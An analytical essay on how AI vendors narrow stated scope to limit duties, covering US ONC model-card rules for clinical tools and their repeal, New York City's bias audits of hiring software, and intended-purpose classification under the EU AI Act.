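Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Suppose a vendor trains a sepsis alert on adult admissions at two large city hospitals, then tests it on 60,000 other adult admissions at the same two hospitals, of which 3,000 (5%) involved sepsis. The alert goes off in 7,200 admissions, including 2,400 of those with sepsis, so it catches 80% of the cases and one alert in three is correct.

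An honest card might contain these entries, shortened here to the fields that matter most:

| Field | Entry | Can the vendor mark it unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Warns staff that a patient may develop sepsis within six hours | No |
| Intended patients | Adults on general wards | No |
| Role in the decision | Prompts an examination; does not diagnose or start treatment | No |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Patients under 18, and small or rural hospitals. We have tested the alert on neither | No |
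| Training data | Adult admissions at two large city teaching hospitals | No |
| Validity, same source | Caught 80% of cases; 33% of alerts were right | No |
| Fairness, same source | Caught 81% of cases in men and 79% in women; 81% in white patients and 76% in Black patients | No |
| External validation and results | Not available | Yes |
| Results in this hospital's patients | Not available | Yes |

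The vendor could easily enforce the age limit by having the software suppress the alert for anyone under 18, since the record contains every patient's date of birth. If the limit appears only on the card, a hospital that switches the alert on everywhere will run it on the children's ward despite the limit. The vendor also knows which of its customers are small or rural, so selling them the alert without comment would be hard to excuse.

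To extend the card to children, the vendor would need to do most of the development again:

1. Define the outcome. Doctors diagnose sepsis in children by different criteria, which an international group revised in 2024, so the adult labels in the training data won't do.
2. Retrain the alert or adjust its inputs for age. A heart rate of 140 is alarming in a resting adult and normal in a newborn.
3. Test it on past admissions of children at hospitals that supplied no training data, and report newborns, young children and teenagers separately.
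4. Run it silently on current patients, with staff seeing no alerts, to check that it works on live data as it did on old records.
5. Switch it on at a few hospitals, and measure both missed cases and unnecessary treatment.

The third step needs the most data. To estimate an 80% detection rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the vendor needs about 246 cases of sepsis (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²) in each age group. If 1% of admitted children develop sepsis, that requires roughly 25,000 admissions per age group.

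A rural hospital treats the same disease in adults, so the vendor could begin by testing the existing alert on the hospital's old records. It would have to check whether laboratory results arrive as quickly as in the city, since an alert that depends on a blood test may come too late. It would also have to track patients whom the hospital transferred elsewhere. These are often the sickest, and without their later records the vendor would mistake some sepsis cases for false alarms.

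Even if the alert works equally well on each kind of patient, a larger share of its alarms may be false in the rural hospital. In the city hospitals, it went off for 4,800 of the 57,000 patients without sepsis, or 8.4%. If only 2% of rural patients develop sepsis, the alert would catch 16 of the 20 cases in every 1,000 admissions and raise about 83 false alarms. Only about one alarm in six would be correct, and nurses may start ignoring them. The vendor might need to raise the alert's threshold, which would make it miss more cases.

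A single rural hospital probably can't answer the question. With 1,000 admissions a year, it would need more than 12 years to collect 246 cases, so the vendor would have to pool records from a dozen or more similar hospitals. The vendor would find most of that cost hard to justify for customers who will buy the alert anyway.

A model can perform much worse at one hospital than at another. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American records vendor, on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's score was the probability that it ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the model scored 0.63 and missed two thirds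 of the patients with sepsis. Epic later revised the model. Under HTI-1, a developer that has no external results like these can mark them, among others, as unavailable.

### Do hospitals read the cards?

No one seems to have published a count of how completely vendors have filled in the cards since January 2025, or a survey of how often hospitals consult them. Researchers can't easily do the count themselves, because HTI-1 requires vendors to show the cards to the software's users but not to the public. No one seems to have compared the cards with vendors' earlier documents either, which would be necessary to find out whether HTI-1 made vendors narrow their claims.

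Before HTI-1, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) checked Epic's documents for 12 widely used models against the items that 15 published guidelines recommend reporting about a medical prediction model. The documents typically contained about 40% of the items that applied. HTI-1 requires far fewer items than the guidelines recommend, so vendors could comply fully and still omit many of the rest.

Many hospitals rely on what the vendor tells them about a model. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues used a 2023 survey of hospitals, conducted before the cards were compulsory. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals got them from their records vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals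 with high operating margins were more likely to have done these checks. Cards could help most at hospitals that don't test their models, but those hospitals may also have no staff to read the cards.

### The proposal to drop the requirement

ONC proposed HTI-5 on 29 December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025) and took comments until 27 February 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. Most of the text is about cutting paperwork and moving to newer standards for exchanging records. For its proposal on model cards, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

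Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the comments on the model cards opposed removing them. The final rule removes them anyway, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, which had required vendors to analyse and reduce those risks and to keep their practices under review. ONC did retreat on other parts of the proposal. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 criteria and keeps the basic privacy and security requirements.

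In the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first argument is probably true, but it isn't enough to support ONC's position. A nurse responding to an alert has no time to read about training data. Some commenters replied that the cards were for the hospital staff who buy and approve software and investigate its failures. A purchasing committee that reads a card once and rejects a bad tool can protect thousands of patients, even if hardly anyone else opens the card. ONC would have a stronger case if it could show that committees ignored the cards too.

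The health department expects savings of $1.55 billion, but this covers all of HTI-5, and the model cards account for an unknown part of it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the underlying figure as $108.1 million a year in perpetuity from 2027, discounted at 7%. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives roughly the $1.55 billion total. Many vendors have already paid to build the screens and write the first cards. They won't recover that money, but they will save on updates and on cards for new tools.

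ONC's third argument is stronger for some tools than for others. FDA still regulates software that predicts an imminent emergency, so it may well treat a sepsis alert as a medical device. Nonalgorithmic points out that many other tools in the record fall outside FDA's review. For those tools, only the discrimination rule is left. It requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. To do that, they need to know what went into the tool, and the vendor had to disclose that on the card.

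Vendors have said little in public about the cards since the final rule came out. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and expected the changes to help both developers and providers. Its statement doesn't mention model cards.

As of early December 2026, HTI-1's requirement is in force for only a few more weeks, because HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives both dates). After that, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 fields into their purchase contracts and request them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, even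 though vendors are least likely to have tested their tools at hospitals of that kind.

The repeal also lets researchers study the hypothesis in reverse. If HTI-1 made vendors add exclusions, some of those exclusions should disappear from new documents in 2027, while the tools stay the same. If vendors added them to limit liability or because hospitals wanted them, the exclusions should remain. Someone would have to save the current cards before vendors take them down, and hospitals are in the best position to do it.

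## Published bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Under HTI-1, vendors had to show their model cards only to the software's users and could leave outside test results blank. New York City's Local Law 144 is stricter on both points. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to score or sort job applicants have had to get an independent auditor to measure how the software's results differ by sex and race, and then publish the findings.

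The law requires testing and disclosure, but it sets no passing score. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between Black and white applicants can post the figures and keep using the tool, as long as it doesn't break other laws against discrimination.

### Who must audit, and what they must publish

The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that employers and employment agencies use in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer needs an audit less than a year old from an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. It must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before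 using it and explain how to ask for another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one.

Most employers rent these tools from vendors, and the law doesn't apply to those vendors. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts duties on the companies that develop hiring systems. Vendors are still often involved in New York's audits. In one example from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records from several employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

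Pooling data from several employers makes an audit cheaper but less informative. One employer might interview everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90, and the same software could treat groups quite differently at the two cut-offs. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found it was often impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

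### The impact ratio and the small-group rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs and a tool picks some of them for interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,210 | 484 | 40% | 1.00 |
| B | 760 | 190 | 25% | 0.625 |
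| C | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.50, but the auditor may omit it |

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Group B's ratio of 0.625 is well below that. Local Law 144 doesn't refer to the rule, so the employer only has to publish the ratio.

Group C makes up 1.5% of the applicants, and DCWP lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that represents less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for leaving it out, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate. A reader who knows the method can therefore divide 20% by 40% to get the missing ratio, though most job applicants probably wouldn't.

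Under this exception, the auditor in DCWP's own sample audit could have omitted the only ratio below 0.8, which was 0.789 for 17 Native American women among 2,571 applicants. If the tool had selected one more of those women, the ratio would have been about 0.90. A figure that unstable can mislead, but omitting it every year means that nobody checks how the tool treats the smallest groups.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss a disparity at an employer that interviews only the top tenth, because two groups may be equally likely to score above the median but differ greatly in how often they reach the top tenth.

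### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits in late 2023 as a job seeker would. They searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

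The students' searches and a follow-up survey of the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent by email.

These numbers look like mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. An employer with no audit on its website may:

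- use no such tool
- use one without knowing about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- have sent its notices privately
- have posted the documents where nobody can find them

They call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

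They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied an audit. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, because of the law. The 26 may not be typical, but their replies suggest that the scope of the law matters more than a shortage of auditors.

### How an employer decides that its tool doesn't count

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DCWP defines this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

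An employer might choose whom to interview by combining a software score (40%), years of experience (30%) and a recruiter's rating (30%). The score has the most weight, so the employer needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33% for the score, 33% for experience and 34% for the recruiter, it no longer needs one, even though the software is the same and most applicants would get the same answer. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers whose managers play the predominant role can "properly note that they are not covered". Gerchick and colleagues describe earlier research which found that industry lobbying helped shape the definition of covered tools.

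Here the employer narrows the tool's role in the decision, not the list of people it serves. Whether that is lawful, and whether it makes any difference to applicants, depends on what recruiters actually do:

| What the employer does | Effect on applicants | Does it break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the score less weight, and recruiters follow the new weights | The score matters less, perhaps only slightly | No |
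| Writes that recruiters decide, while they go on following the score | None | Yes, if the score still outweighs everything else |
| Knows the law covers the tool and posts no audit | None | Yes |
| Stops using the tool | People or other software choose | No |

The second row describes a paper exclusion. The third describes non-compliance without any change in what the employer claims about the tool. On the employer's website, all four can look the same, and some employers' statements make them harder to tell apart. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

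An investigator with access to the employer's records could often tell these cases apart. If software scores 1,000 applicants and 95 of the 100 people interviewed are among the 100 highest scorers, the software is probably making the decision. Recruiters might have picked the same people anyway, so a better test would hide the scores from some recruiters and see whether their choices change. Outside researchers can't compare scores with interviews or run this test.

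We also don't know how employers used their tools before July 2023, so we can't tell whether the law made any of them narrow a tool's role. Some of the 23 employers that said the law didn't cover them may never have given the software much weight.

### Results that employers chose to publish

Employers have a good reason not to publish a poor result, since a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for a single continuing violation is up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a lawsuit can cost much more. The law doesn't say whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation, which could raise the fine. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas,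 though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Employers left out 20% of the ratios under the small-group rule.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be reconciled with the earlier finding because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one, sometimes for a very small group, is enough to count the audit in the 53%. The second collection was also larger and more recent. Still, many employers published unfavourable figures, so fear of lawsuits hasn't kept all the bad results hidden.

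Even a good ratio may mean little if many applicants didn't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 Asian applicants, the same rate as for the most selected group, so the ratio is 1. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Asian and the tool rejected every one, the true rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.67. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead had the same racial mix as the others, the figure would be 28%.

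Some audits did not usefully test the hiring tool. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the real software scores people.

### Did publication drive out poor tools?

Defenders of the law can reply that a missing audit may be a success, because the law protects applicants if it leads an employer to drop software that it expects to produce an embarrassing result. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. The company that kept its tools out of New York hiring is another example. Its decision resembles an enforced exclusion because it gave up the use instead of disclaiming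 it.

This is evidence that the law deterred employers from using some tools, but it doesn't show that those tools were worse than the ones they kept. A cautious employer might abandon a fair tool to avoid the paperwork. Applicants then face human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the tool, and no law requires an audit of them.

The law may also have encouraged testing. A month after it took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, including five from vendors that had no duty to publish anything but presumably wanted to reassure customers. It is harder to tell whether they improved their software. Only 13 of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Without version numbers, a better ratio could also come from either a better tool or different applicants.

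Pressure from job seekers is unlikely to have had much effect. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in their searches and often found nothing, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that it received only two. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A helpline worker told one caller to complain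 to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts such audits, note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had published audits. The comparison therefore shows how poorly DCWP checked companies that were at least trying to comply, but not how many of the companies that published no audit were breaking the law.

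DCWP struggled partly because it lacked money and expertise. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. In its response to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had hardly looked. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools, which could show how much weight a score really has. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

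Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became head of the agency in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under him, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

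The New York City Council doesn't appear to have changed Local Law 144's definition or added a passing score, but *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. In May, council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. State bills that Fisher Phillips describes would go further by closing the gap in the definition and letting applicants sue vendors as well as employers. Until legislators close that gap, DCWP would have to investigate employers that have published nothing to find out which have really reduced the software's role.

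## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

New York City puts its audit duty on employers, and an employer can escape it by giving the software less weight in the decision. The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has someone develop it. The Act calls businesses that use the system deployers. A provider's duties depend largely on what it says the system is for.

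The strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems, and they don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as cars and toys, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Because no provider has yet had to comply, this case provides evidence about incentives but can't show whether the duties improve safety.

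### From the provider's description to its duties

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* covers the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, other statements and the technical documentation, so sales claims can count as much as the manual. Under US device law, FDA can also consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how people use it, neither of which the EU definition mentions.

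Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that must pass an outside safety check, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting CVs for recruitment, scoring exams and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The same software can be high-risk in one use and not in another. A system that grades university students is high-risk, but one that grades learners in a language app is not if the course leads to no accreditation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

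A provider whose system is on the list can still claim an exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment, but not if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, register the system and show regulators the reasons if they ask. These duties cover only systems on the list, so they don't seem to apply to a provider that excludes every listed use, and the EU's database would then have no record of the exclusion.

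Once a system is high-risk, the provider's description of its purpose also determines what data the provider needs. *Article 10* requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and to suit the intended place and setting. For example, a company that offers software for ranking applicants for all jobs across the EU needs data on warehouse workers in Portugal and nurses in Finland. It would need a much smaller data set if it offered the software only for graduate office jobs in Ireland.

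That gives the company an incentive to narrow its stated scope, though doing so is reasonable if it really sells only to those Irish employers. Even with a narrower scope, the company must still examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

Article 13 then requires the provider to make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Under a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the instructions must describe the system's capabilities, its performance limits and foreseeable circumstances that affect its use. The Irish limit would appear in these instructions, where an employer in Portugal could read it before buying. Unlike the 1994 US drug rule, the Act also requires the provider to test the system for the uses the provider claims.

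### Misuse that the provider could foresee

An Irish employer might use the graduate software to rank applicants for senior management jobs. The Act calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from behaviour the provider could have expected. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. The provider therefore can't ignore the risks to senior applicants just because its instructions exclude them.

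Article 9 is less clear about what the provider must do about the risk of misuse. The step that calls for protective measures refers only to the risks of using the system for its intended purpose. But a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated, which include the risks of misuse.

*Recital 65*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says the instructions should cover foreseeable misuse that may create risks. It says addressing such misuse should not require further training of the system, but encourages providers to consider such training. On the most lenient reading, a warning about senior jobs would be enough. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes the stricter view that providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. The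 recital doesn't rule out this stricter view, because a company can block senior jobs with a simple filter and no extra training.

A larger gap is that Article 9 applies only to systems that are already high-risk. If the developer of a general chatbot successfully excludes hiring from its intended purpose, Article 9 doesn't oblige the developer to consider employers who will use the chatbot for hiring anyway, however easy that use is to foresee.

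### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool therefore takes on the provider's duties, and the developer stops being the provider of that specific system.

The developer normally has to help the new provider. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limits and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The employer might then have to show that the training data were representative without knowing what the data were.

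So by ruling out high-risk use, a developer avoids the high-risk duties itself and also avoids helping customers to meet them. The more help Article 25 demands from developers that haven't ruled it out, the more that one sentence is worth. (Whether the sentence also protects the developer against claims for harm depends on other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive.)

Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The requirement has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. It should help a company that builds a hiring product on another firm's model with that firm's consent, but it probably does little for an employer that violates the developer's terms, because the developer would not want to sign an agreement.

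The employer may not know that it has become a provider. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" in the CEE Legal Matters article. It is unclear whether a company has changed a chatbot's purpose if one recruiter pastes CVs into it against company policy. A rejected applicant could discover what happened by asking for their personal data. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an employer with a turnover of €300 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, or 5% of its turnover.

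A fair argument for giving the employer the duties is that it decided to use the chatbot on applicants, it knows what the job involves, and the developer can't watch every customer. But the employer has the least information about the system and often has little power to demand more.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, raised this problem while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Its *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy, and refused liability for most kinds of damage. The institute argued that small businesses couldn't negotiate better terms and would be left with checks they couldn't carry out. Those terms are now three years old, and refusing a warranty is different from excluding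 a use, but a small business has just as little power to negotiate over an exclusion.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The Act gave developers of general-purpose systems a reason to write "no high-risk uses" into their terms, and some did this long before its duties for high-risk systems applied. The Act didn't settle whether this wording would exempt them from those duties.

In the CEE Legal Matters article, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance set out the developers' best argument. A developer can say that it never designed its system for a high-risk purpose, and that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. Regulators might answer that a developer whose policy permits a high-risk use has accepted that use as part of the product.

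The Commission proposed an answer on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for guidance on Article 6. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deals with systems that have many purposes:

1. If the provider's materials present the system as broadly useful, and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This holds "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.
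2. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, overall presentation or product positioning promote them.
3. The provider should describe any limit clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

The transcription company in the earlier example could leave children unmentioned, but under paragraph 12, the provider of a general system would become subject to the high-risk duties if it didn't address high-risk uses. It also couldn't rely on excluding those uses in the small print while its sales team said the opposite.

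Under paragraph 10 of the draft, foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet under paragraph 12 foreseeability helps determine what that purpose is. The two paragraphs can be reconciled by first checking whether the developer has properly excluded the use. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank applicants is misusing it if the developer properly excluded that use, but is using it for an intended purpose if the developer didn't exclude it.

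The guidelines are not final. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). It doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

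### One chatbot, three versions

Suppose a company sells businesses a general chatbot whose underlying model can rank 200 CVs, but its terms forbid customers from using it to rank job applicants. Suppose the terms also forbid every other use on the high-risk list, since under paragraph 12 leaving even one open could make the chatbot high-risk. Whether the chatbot is high-risk then depends on how the company markets and designs it.

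| Version | Marketing | Product | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advertises faster shortlisting and features a happy recruiter | Includes a ready-made "compare candidates" prompt | High-risk |
| B | Advertises "an assistant for every task in your business" and never mentions hiring | Ranks applicants if a user asks | Probably high-risk |
| C | States on the website, in sales material and in the instructions that the chatbot is not for ranking applicants | Refuses to rank applicants but will put CVs into a common format | Not high-risk |

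Version A is the sham that paragraph 12 describes. The company can meet the high-risk duties for hiring, which would be earned coverage, or it can delete the recruiter's story and the prompt. Deleting them would take an afternoon, and many recruiters would probably keep using the chatbot.

Version B is the hardest to classify. The company can say that its terms exclude hiring and that its marketing never promotes the chatbot for hiring. But the phrase "every task in your business" contradicts the terms, and because the limit appears only there, the company has not described it coherently in all its materials. A regulator following the draft would probably treat the chatbot as high-risk, though a court might be reluctant to hold that a company intends a use its contracts forbid.

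In version C the company can safely keep the formatting function. The draft excludes tools that only structure the data in CVs, provided they don't affect the substance of decisions, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). Tools that score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, even when a recruiter makes the final choice. A provider can't avoid that classification by splitting the work among several tools, because their combined effect on the outcome counts. Cutting the software score from 40% to 33% of the decision, as the New York employer did, would probably not change the classification here.

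Suppose the company behind version C keeps all its wording but removes the refusals because they annoy customers, so employers can use the chatbot to rank applicants again. Paragraph 12 deals with how the company describes the system and doesn't require it to block anything. The chatbot would therefore probably stay outside the high-risk category, and the company's duties would stay the same, even though the exclusion is no longer enforced. A regulator could argue that a chatbot which readily ranks CVs "effectively provides for" that use, but the draft applies those words to the provider's presentation, examples and product positioning, not to how the system responds to requests.

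The employer's duties also depend on the version. An employer using version A is only a deployer of a high-risk system, and the chatbot company has the provider's duties. An employer that adapts version C for hiring may become the provider itself. Employers that understand this will want a product whose maker permits its use in hiring, and Savova says the most advanced buyers already look at acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences. Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing expects developers could compete on which uses they allow. That would give some of them a commercial reason to test their products for hiring instead of excluding that use.

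### Does the draft reward exclusion?

Paragraph 12 penalizes providers whose marketing contradicts an exclusion and rewards those who repeat the exclusion everywhere, whether or not the product enforces it. Few buyers would notice a ban in the terms of service, but they might well notice one on the sales page. If many of them heed it and leave, the provider, like the transcription company, has more reason to test. By making providers show the exclusion to buyers, the draft makes it a less attractive substitute for testing.

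This probably won't change the choice for most developers of general chatbots. Ranking applicants is likely to bring in a small share of their revenue, while the high-risk duties would require them to manage risks, govern their data, keep detailed technical documentation and monitor the system after sale. A company that sells only hiring software can't exclude hiring, so it has to meet these duties. We should expect developers of general systems to exclude hiring and specialist firms to test for it. Applicants gain if employers then switch to the specialist products, as defenders of the exclusion hope. But if employers quietly keep using the chatbots, the developer's duties won't protect applicants, and employers may have duties they don't know about.

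Developers that would rather comply don't yet know exactly what compliance involves. The EU asked its standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliament. A developer knows roughly what it costs to rewrite a website but can't easily estimate the cost of meeting unfinished standards.

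Lawyers disagree about how many general systems paragraph 12 would make high-risk. DLA Piper starts from the view that the user of a general system defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, though Article 25 can produce a similar result. DLA Piper still concludes that paragraph 12 creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and that this may be hard to rebut.

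Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, takes the more categorical position stated in the title of Smith (2026), *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026) reads the draft as requiring both that the provider has not consistently excluded a high-risk use and that the use is reasonably foreseeable. Smith's reading fits the draft's wording better, because "in particular" suggests that foreseeability strengthens the case but is not required. The difference hardly matters for a capable chatbot, since almost every use on the list is foreseeable.

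The firms' practical advice is more uniform. Jones Day tells providers to rule out unwanted high-risk uses "expressly and unambiguously" in their documents. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. This is sensible advice from lawyers writing about classification. It suggests that many providers will respond to the guidelines first by editing their documents, though it doesn't establish what they will do.

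A researcher could check this by saving the terms, sales pages and instructions of general chatbots now and comparing them with the versions in force after December 2027. Products that the same companies sell only outside the EU would be a useful comparison group, unless the companies use the European wording everywhere. The researcher would also have to ask each chatbot to rank a set of CVs, because the documents alone can't show whether it refuses, as in version C, or has the same wording but complies.

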